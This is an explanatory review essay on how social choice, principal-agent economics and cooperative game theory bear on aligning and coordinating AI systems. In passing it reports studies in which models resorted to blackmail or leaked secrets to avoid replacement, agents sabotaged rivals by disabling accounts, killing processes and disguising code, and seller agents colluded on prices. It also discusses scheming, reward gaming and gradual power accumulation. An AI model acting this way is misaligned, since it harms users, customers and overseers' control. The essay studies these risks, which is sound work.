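These proofs show that the failures are possible but not that they are common in commercial models, which often learn their features along with their weights. The proofs still concern a training method that companies use, and the standard it fails comes from social choice theory.

### Alignment as a choice among impacts on people

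*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) proposes choosing a model by what it does to people. It defines a model's impact as the average effects of all its decisions on a list of features, compared with choosing at random.

Suppose a model decides where a charity sends surplus food. Compared with a coin toss, it chooses recipients who are on average 0.3 units poorer, but drivers travel on average 0.1 units further. Someone who gives poverty a weight of 2 and short journeys a weight of 1 gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone with weights of 1 and 4 loses 0.1, so they would prefer the coin toss.

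Each person's benefit is a weighted sum of the same few numbers, and so is the total. The achievable impacts form a convex shape, which means any blend of two of them is also achievable, at least approximately. Finding the impact with the highest total is then a standard linear optimisation problem. A developer can also add conditions, such as a limit on how much anyone may lose. The solution then works like maximising the total with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the limit.

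In this framework, if users ask the same mix of questions as in training, RLHF on pooled labels has the same average impact as picking a rater at random for each question and giving the answer that person would choose. If raters also answer without error, no rater can gain by lying, because each comparison is settled separately. In the earlier example, the raters who favoured A could gain by lying only because the developer trained the model to always give the top-scoring answer. Following random raters can still produce very bad results when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, as with the Pell Grants.

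Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to recorded human choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Maximising total benefit, RLHF and picking random raters all left some of these people worse off than random answers would have. Setting a limit on harm protected them but lowered the average benefit, and a few people accounted for most of that decrease. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what mattered and differed in how strongly they felt. They disagreed more fundamentally about trolley problems and chatbot answers.

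Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these effects from simple models of each person's preferences. The models describe the chatbot answers with only 15 features, and the guarantees cover only what those features capture. Using the framework also requires knowing what questions people will ask after release.

### What developers have done

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project, announced by Anthropic in 2023, in which a team collected statements from the public, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own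 constitution. But the chosen principles applied to every user, including those who disagreed with them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The survey could affect the models because the Model Spec guides training, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. In both cases the public supplied opinions, and company staff or their collaborators decided how to turn them into principles.

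Leading developers do not appear to use the newer voting rules to train their released models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning and maximal lotteries among the methods that make the choice of rule more explicit, but notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice. *Differential Voting* (2026) supplies training objectives that correspond to several classical voting rules, so developers could try other rules by changing the objective.

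### Is this alignment or policy?

A sceptic can say that choosing whose preferences count is a political decision. Once someone has made it, the technical problem remains, as it did for the owner alone on an island with one AI system. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept part of this division, writing that who should set the weights is "a governance question that we do not address". Critch, too, valued social choice largely as preparation for future governance demands. The choice of weights also affects whether AI serves a small minority, as in Kosoy's outcome B, but a system could serve a minority and be perfectly aligned with it.

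The reply is that developers can't leave the decision for later. In *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) argued that every current method of aligning language models uses human input at some point, so someone must decide which humans to ask and how to combine their answers. If nobody decides, the training objective determines this by default. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and treats the known defects of voting rules as ways alignment can fail.

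The best evidence for this reply comes from cases with no political disagreement. One person can want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and combining those two aims is like combining the votes of two people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave), with one safe and one harmful answer in each pair. A reward model trained only on judgements of harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. One trained on a mixture of harmlessness and helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the figure to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only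 from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

Fixing that flaw brings the system closer to what its developer wants, and no treaty or election would have found it. Both points also hold when a reward model's ranking contradicts a unanimous preference. Social choice theory therefore helps technical alignment when it shows that a training objective misrepresents the judgements it was built from. It helps much less with the sceptic's main concern, that a model's motive may not match the objective it was trained on.

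## Whether theories of human institutions apply to AI systems

Voting theory applies fairly directly to AI training because the voters are still people. Theories are harder to apply when an AI system takes the place of a person in them, such as an employee or a royal adviser. Economists developed their theories of delegation for people who need wages, compete for jobs and can be taken to court. In 2019 a dispute began over whether those theories are useful for understanding AI risk.

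### Hanson's challenge

Christiano described two ways people could gradually lose control of AI. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, and society drifts away from what people really want. In the other, systems that seek influence behave well on every test until they no longer need to.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that these stories don't fit what economists know about agents, meaning people you pay to help you. When you and rival agents can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than it would take to hire them. The extra is called an "agency rent". For example, if a plumber would do a repair for £200 but charges £260 because you can't tell how long the job should take, the agency rent is £60. You may also get a worse repair than you wanted, which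 Hanson calls agency failure.

Hanson expects rents and failures to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If better AI doubles what people gain, it may also double what they lose to their agents, but they still come out ahead. He took Christiano to be predicting losses so large that people would end up worse off. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy and when agents can easily coordinate, but not that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would do worse with abler ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

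Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered Hanson with examples of child monarchs deposed by the officials who served them. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed and probably killed him. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, which punish the worst betrayals. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions or rivals will also restrain AI systems.

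A commenter objected that these examples show little unless advisers overthrow children more often than they overthrow adults. The objection is fair if the examples are used as evidence about clever agents, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's point about institutions. Another comment noted that a model in which everyone is perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter.

### What the literature contained

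In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature on agency and consulted several economists. They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high agency rents, and he said it didn't. In his scenario, AI systems would earn ordinary rents, and the main loss would come later, when they used their accumulated wealth and influence for their own ends. Agency models measure only what an agent extracts from a job. If a gardener overcharges you, buys a gun with the money and shoots you, the models cover the overcharging but not the shooting. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature does not contradict Christiano's scenario but provides little evidence about how likely it is.

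They also considered scenarios in which an AI system finds a catastrophic action that its designers never thought of. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal, the person who delegates the task, knows every action the agent could take. This assumption rules out such accidents, so the modest rents these models predict are not evidence against them.

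Two other findings by Carlier and Davidson suggest that the existing results are hard to transfer to AI systems. They found only two papers in which the principal was more boundedly rational than the agent, meaning less able to work out the best choice. A commenter pointed out that they had not described their search method, so it is hard to check whether they missed any papers. They also found that the results were brittle. A change in how effort affects output can completely change the best way to pay someone, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another.

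Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement because they thought people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. One commenter doubted that people would notice the problem promptly. Another commenter said that "contract" is a metaphor for the goals a developer gives the system, so no court has to enforce it.

Hanson replied that one can criticise any theory for its unrealistic assumptions. He argued that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, so if this unawareness mattered much, economists would have had good reason to model it. Carlier and Davidson said that a few such models exist but that we learn little from them. In one paper's model, for example, an employer doesn't know that a worker can boost short-term results at the firm's expense, and the employer is harmed as a result. Hanson answered that the model of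 supply and demand is also simple, but still useful.

Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful. But the main disagreement about AI accidents is whether developers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model that assumes they will can't settle it.

Carlier and Davidson were more hopeful about building new models to estimate the rents that AI agents could earn. Complex tasks and poor monitoring would tend to raise rents. Competition might lower them, because it is much easier to copy an AI system than to train another human expert. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems become rich by earning rents. Estimating those rents would therefore help people judge how much power AI systems might gain, but it would not directly help anyone train a system to have the right goals.

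### A contract for unknown actions

Some economists, including Bergemann, Koh and Morris, do model a principal who doesn't know what the agent can do. Carroll (2015) does too, in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, and proves the theorem on linear contracts that UK AISI hopes to extend. The principal in that theorem knows only some of the agent's possible actions, can see only the output, can't pay less than zero, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

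Suppose the employer knows of one action, which produces 100 on average and costs the agent 16 in effort. The employer offers the agent 40 per cent of the output.

1. The known action would earn the agent 40, which leaves 24 after the cost of the effort.
2. The agent will choose a different action only if it is at least as good for them, so they always end up with at least 24.
3. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's average pay must also be at least 24.
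4. That pay is 40 per cent of the output, so the output must average at least 60, and the employer keeps at least 36.

The employer would keep 60 if the agent took the known action. But the agent might find a way to produce 61 with no effort. That would earn the agent 24.4, slightly more than the known action would, and leave the employer 36.6.

For any share *s*, the same steps give a guarantee of (1 − *s*)/*s* × (100*s* − 16), which simplifies to 116 − 100*s* − 16/*s*.

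| Agent's share | Agent's gain from the known action | Lowest average output | Employer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 30% | 14 | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| 40% | 24 | 60 | 36 |
| 50% | 34 | 68 | 34 |
| 60% | 44 | 73.3 | 29.3 |

A small share gives the agent little reason to produce much, but a large one gives away too much of the output. The best share is the square root of the ratio of cost to output, here √(16/100), or 40 per cent. The guarantee is then (√100 − √16)², or 36.

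A bonus contract can do much worse. If the employer pays a bonus of 40 once output reaches 50, an agent who can produce exactly 50 for free will collect the bonus and leave the employer 10.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can benefit privately from an unknown action, because the third step then fails. If the agent could gain up to 20 by using the employer's equipment for a side business, the best guarantee would fall from 36 to 16, and the agent's share would be 60 per cent. If the private gain could reach 84, no contract would guarantee the employer anything. Carroll warns that the model does not suit cases where an agent could gain a great deal from bad behaviour, such as stealing all the output.

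The guarantee also fails if an action can do damage that the agent's pay does not reflect. Suppose an AI system that writes software finds an action that produces 100 in measured output at no cost but destroys customer records worth 500. With a 40 per cent share, the system gets 40 from this action and 24 from the known one, so it destroys the records. The company keeps 60 and loses 500, a net loss of 440. The system would make the same choice if the records were worth 5 million, so there is no limit to what the company could lose.

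Measuring the damage doesn't fully solve the problem if the system's pay still can't go below zero. Suppose measured output can now fall to −500. Carroll's formula counts output from the lowest possible level, so the known action counts as producing 600. The best guarantee is (√600 − √16)² − 500, or about −80. In the worst case, the company would be better off not using the system. Alignment researchers worry about damaging actions that a developer neither anticipates nor penalises enough.

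### Gaps in contracts and rewards

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour during training, are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and covering every case would take too much work. People also leave things out of contracts when a court couldn't verify them, much as engineers leave out goals they don't know how to turn into a reward. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should expect rewards to be wrong and look for the best imperfect ones, as economists do with contracts.

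In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for tasks that are easy to measure can draw effort away from those that aren't. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for speed but hard to reward it for being considerate to other drivers, so designers might reward speed less strongly.

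The comparison is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary may still teach well out of pride or concern for the children, while a system trained only by reward has no such motive unless its training has produced one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that human agents have their own goals while designers set an AI system's goals, but they argue that a conflict of interest can still arise when the reward differs from what people want.

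Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI researchers can learn most from the institutions that fill gaps in human contracts. Suppose a worker is paid to move boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker will walk around it even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because they might have to pay for it, lose their job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult human norms in a similar way. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, since the boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred.

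Research on incomplete contracts gives alignment researchers a problem to work on, but no method for solving it. It also shows why results about human contracts may not transfer to AI systems, since a contract that works for a person may depend on courts, reputation and shame. A language model can learn from human writing that people dislike broken vases, but it may not act on that knowledge. The 2025 paper *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* discusses incomplete contracting for language models and describes its specific implications for them as underexplored.

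### When AI systems delegate to one another

Developers increasingly build systems in which a supervisor model divides a job among other models and combines their results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the economics of agency applies to these systems because they have hidden information and may have conflicting goals. For example, a model that reads 50 documents and returns a one-page summary has information that its supervisor lacks. The supervisor could read all 50 documents, but then delegating would have little point. As evidence of conflicting goals, the paper cites Anthropic's 2025 simulations, in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

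Some researchers compare two kinds of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to standard ideas in economics. A model that is already secretly acting against the people it works for is like an employee who shirks when nobody is looking, which economists call moral hazard. A model that hides its real goals until people trust it is like a seller who hides a used car's faults, which is a case of adverse selection.

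Economists often recommend paying for results to discourage shirking. In one example, the owner of a gold mine can't see how hard a miner works. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 otherwise, and hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Rauba and colleagues leave open what kind of contract would have this effect on a language model.

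The paper answers some of the objections from 2020 better than others. It measures agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what happened, which is broader than agency rents because it can include harm that does not enrich the agent. The paper also defends the assumption that AI agents are rational, on the grounds that developers train them to optimise objectives. But it does not model principals who are less capable than their agents, which was Carlier and Davidson's concern. The difference in capability may be smaller when one AI model supervises another, though people still have to oversee the whole system.

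Rauba and colleagues concede that "contract" is ill-defined for language models, and suggest that releasing a model to the public might count as entering into one. They don't address actions the principal has never thought of. They also offer no new theorem or experiment, so the paper doesn't show whether particular results from economics hold for AI systems.

### Minds as coalitions

Some researchers go further and claim that a single mind works much like a group. If so, theories of bargaining and voting might describe what happens inside one AI system, including how its motives form. These theories could then be relevant to the sceptics' main concern about mismatched motives.

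Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, calls his version coalitional agency. He thinks of an agent as a group of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, each of which may itself be a group. He objects that maximising Harsanyi's weighted total of satisfaction can be a poor way for such a group to share things. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes, and each one's satisfaction is proportional to the number they get. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the total is highest when Alice gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total, including one that gives Bob nothing.

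Ngo suggests that the members should agree on a procedure that gives each a reason to be honest and keep the deal. For example, Alice could cut a cake and let Bob choose a piece. Inside a mind, the parts might use something like a prediction market to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values.

Critics replied that Harsanyi's approach can handle the cake example, because Alice and Bob could agree in advance to give all the cakes to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, and both could expect to get more than half on average. Ngo answered that both would then have a reason to lie about the costs, and the loser would have a reason to break the agreement. He describes his own theory as vague and tentative.

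In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, such as companies made up of departments. The theory should describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing and represent their goals and beliefs. It should also describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense. Kulveit hopes it could even express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He knew of no good theory of this kind when he wrote.

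Researchers have since worked out some parts of these ideas mathematically. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and treat more probable outcomes as ones that it likes more. Its satisfaction with an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. Suppose two parts of one person's mind have different plans for the evening:

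| | Dinner with friends | Quiet night in | Dancing | Average satisfaction of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | −0.62 |
| Second part alone | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% | −0.62 |
| Ordinary average of the two | 70% | 15% | 15% | −1.47 |
| Multiplicative average of the two | 95.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% | −0.53 |

The ordinary average makes both parts worse off, because each often gets the evening it hates. The multiplicative average is the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 100 per cent. It gives dinner, which both parts like, a higher probability than the ordinary average does, and leaves both better off.

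Lee and colleagues proved that all the members of a group can gain from multiplicative averaging if there are at least three possible outcomes, but that two agents with different views can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets them all gain. Even when an agent gains by joining a group, parts of that agent may lose.

Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to alignment. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful part of a model but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost the same. If the other helpful parts keep their weight, under certain conditions a hostile part must gain weight to balance the change. They prove that, for small changes, drawing out the hostile part and then suppressing it can reduce bad behaviour more than strengthening the helpful part alone. This is a possible alignment technique, but the proof concerns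 an idealised model, and they caution that its parts need not correspond to anything researchers could find inside a real network.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) developed a test of when a group counts as a single agent. A group passes if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts how it will respond to changes. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent.

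The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the voting rule. When each country used the median vote, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6 per cent compared with assuming that nothing would change. The reduction was 95 per cent under a rule designed to make honest voting worthwhile, but the error rose by 9.3 per cent when each country followed one citizen chosen at random. The simulation shows that the rules within a group can affect whether it behaves like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give one theorem on when a group will not form a meaningful agent, but leave a general theory of when collective agents emerge to future work.

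## Whether aligned systems cooperate without further research

Suppose alignment research succeeds, and every AI system tries to do what its own user wants. Coordination research would add little if these systems cooperated well anyway, or if they could work out how to cooperate without human help. Researchers have studied the first possibility using theory and experiments on groups of language models. The second is harder to test because it mostly concerns systems more capable than today's.

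### Almost aligned agents with a terrible equilibrium

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Humanity wants the service to be as good as possible. Each agent wants this too, but it also gets a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equally good. These are some of the payoffs, with the first agent's listed first:

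| | Second chooses 7 | Second chooses 6 | Second chooses 5 | Second chooses 1 | Second chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses 7 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 6 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

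If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. Either could then get 10 by dropping to 6, because the service loses 1 point of quality while that agent's bonus rises from 2 to 4. If both are at 6, each gains by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0. At 0 neither can go lower, and an agent that raised its quality alone would lose its bonus. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each and humanity nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would end up there.

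The bonus doesn't have to be large relative to the range of quality for the agents to undercut each other. A bonus of 4 looks large for agents that are supposed to be almost perfectly aligned when quality only goes up to 7. If quality ran from 0 to 700 in steps of 1, the same bonus would be less than 1 per cent of the range, and the agents would still undercut each other all the way down. An agent that drops one step loses 1 and gains half the bonus, so undercutting stops benefiting it only when the bonus is below 2. With a bonus that small, both agents could stay at the top quality, but they could also get stuck at any lower one.

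The example proves that a small selfish interest in each agent can be enough to ruin the joint result. It doesn't show how often real systems face such a game, or that perfectly aligned agents would fail, since without the bonus both agents would want exactly what humanity wants. An alignment researcher could therefore call the bonus leftover misalignment and try to remove it. Conitzer and Oesterheld offer a second reading that avoids this objection. The same payoffs could belong to two agents, each perfectly aligned with one of two groups of people whose interests conflict slightly. Neither agent then has a motive that its owners would reject, and the structure of the game causes the failure.

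The agents in the example also play only once and can't make agreements. If they played repeatedly, each could threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other undercut it. Software may also have ways to cooperate that people lack, because one program can read another's code. Suppose two owners each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move.

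Two copies of this program will simulate each other, and each simulation will contain another. Eventually one simulation hits the 1 per cent case and cooperates, and the rest copy it. If one program always defected, the other would cooperate only 1 per cent of the time, so the defector would earn 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 instead of 3. Neither owner gains by switching programs. The result assumes that each program sees the code the other will actually run, and it doesn't explain how a learning system would come to reason this way.

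### Language models in one-off dilemmas

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 dilemmas. They had GPT-5.1 turn the AI risks involving several parties in a public collection into stories with the structure of a simple game. In one story, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model answered separately for both sides, without communication. The researchers counted how often the two answers together produced the highest total payoff.

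The models achieved this in 61 per cent of scenarios. The table shows six of them in three of the games. In chicken, the worst result comes when neither side gives way, as with two drivers heading straight for each other. In a stag hunt, both sides do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky because the other side may not.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All scenarios |
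|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma isn't necessarily misaligned. In the weapons story, Grok advised the minister to speed up and Claude Opus advised a limit. Speeding up is better for the minister's country whatever the rival does. If the minister cares only about how the country fares, Grok's advice serves its user better, and both countries end up worse off because of the game they are in. If the minister also wants to avoid an arms race, Claude's advice may be closer to what they want. The benchmark scores models on the total for both sides, so it measures something different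 from intent alignment.

The failures in stag hunts have another cause, since both sides want the same result and only need to trust each other to reach it. GPT-5.2 still reached it in just 31 per cent of cases when playing against itself. Better communication or prediction could fix that without changing what either side wants.

Cobben and colleagues also borrowed five remedies from mechanism design and described them in prompts to six of the models. Telling both sides that a trusted mediator had recommended an action raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while telling them about a binding contract raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts increased head-on crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, as models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. The experiment used no real mediator or court, so these figures show how models respond to descriptions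 of institutions. They still suggest that a remedy that helps in one game may do harm in another.

### Groups that share a resource or a goal

In GovSim, an earlier experiment that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, a group of language model agents fishes in the same lake. The fish left at the end of each month multiply, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely if everyone limits their catch. Most models of the time overfished until the stock collapsed. Piatti and colleagues found that these models often failed to work out how their own catch would affect the group later, so limited competence contributed to the overfishing, as well as incentives.

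Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar collapse among newer agents. Several agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The structure of the game was partly responsible, since each agent had a reason to send more requests when the others did. The agents' similarity made the problem worse, because copies of one model tend to respond to a problem in the same way at the same time. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to collaborate.

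Agents with a common goal have no conflict of interest, but they can still plan badly. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) reports an informal demonstration in which 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in the video game Minecraft with instructions to build a thriving civilisation. They cut down nearly every tree within reach in 90 seconds. They spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters, short of food, and set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits. The agent listed first in the directory became their leader. Nobody told the agents to build institutions, but they didn't build them quickly or well enough to avoid scarcity. The demonstration had only one run and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the rules helped.

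The most successful team so far also had a single goal. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of Anthropic's model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

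Anthropic's first attempts at the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform built for mathematics solved the problem in September. By November, a newer model succeeded with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing it. Better tools and models therefore fixed the original failure, which was one of memory and organisation. But the task was unusually easy to divide, and a computer could check every step. The agents also weren't serving users with different interests, so the result is weak evidence about the cases that worry Critch.

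### Agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to those cases. It tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where simulated users share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the task, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

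A single agent that serves everyone knows what all of them want and has no rival, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of lost information. The remedies give some clues. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than trying again did, so at least some of those failures were apparently due to carelessness. An agent that makes things up about another user has a different problem, which alignment researchers would want to fix even if the agent had only one user.

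In a more extreme test, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's. In other runs an agent gave up. Some agents eventually realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions, apologised, agreed a truce and asked for a human to decide.

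The instructions created the conflict by making it impossible for all three agents to succeed, but they didn't force the agents to use sabotage. A reasonable user who wants a program rewritten in Rust would not want malicious code planted on a colleague's machine, so an agent that plants it has misjudged or ignored its user's wishes. Better single/single alignment should help prevent this. The agents that settled also needed the skill of seeing the situation from the others' side, which Anthropic suspects is one component of successful coordination.

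Some groups cooperate too well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listing. Each agent served its seller at the customers' expense.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses cases from 2025 and 2026 to argue that safety often doesn't carry over from single agents to groups. Remedies can also work against each other. If developers train agents to defer to a team, the agents may join in when the team misbehaves, but training them to resist exploitation may make them quicker to fight. Better cooperation is therefore safe only if someone has also considered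 whom the agents are cooperating against.

### Whether more capable models cooperate more

Measurements so far suggest that some cooperative skills improve reliably as models become more capable, but they don't suggest the same for the choice to cooperate. If both improved reliably, coordination research could wait for better models.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but the facts each agent held privately, taken together, favoured the right one. Groups of the most capable model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the facts made even the best groups less accurate. Newer models were also better at noticing when a source was lying. In the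 contest over programming languages, 98 per cent of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement.

The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action more quickly.

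Willingness to cooperate seems to depend more on the developer than on capability. Cobben and colleagues found no steady relationship between capability and the share of good outcomes. In prisoner's dilemmas, the small Llama 3.2 3B cooperated with itself 77 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 79 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the more recent GPT-5.1. Anthropic's two models had the highest average. All of these models have since been replaced, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will make their successors more cooperative.

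More careful reasoning does not always help either. When the researchers added explicit numerical payoffs to prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models made the self-interested choice in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. In the written reasoning of four models, thinking about maximising one's own payoff was much more common before bad outcomes, and thinking about everyone's welfare was more common before good ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the goal a model is reasoning towards.

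*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that greater capability will produce cooperation. Developers mostly train and test AI systems on data and benchmarks that don't react to the system. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. Suppose a trading program discovers that prices usually rise on Friday afternoons and buys heavily every Friday morning. Other traders will notice and start buying on Thursday, and the pattern will disappear. A more capable system can exploit a pattern in old data more heavily, which makes the pattern disappear sooner as others react.

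Trivedi and colleagues describe cooperation as the process by which a society settles on one of several stable arrangements, some much better than others. No system can achieve that on its own by solving a fixed task. They therefore want developers to test systems against opponents that adapt, and to design institutions along with the systems.

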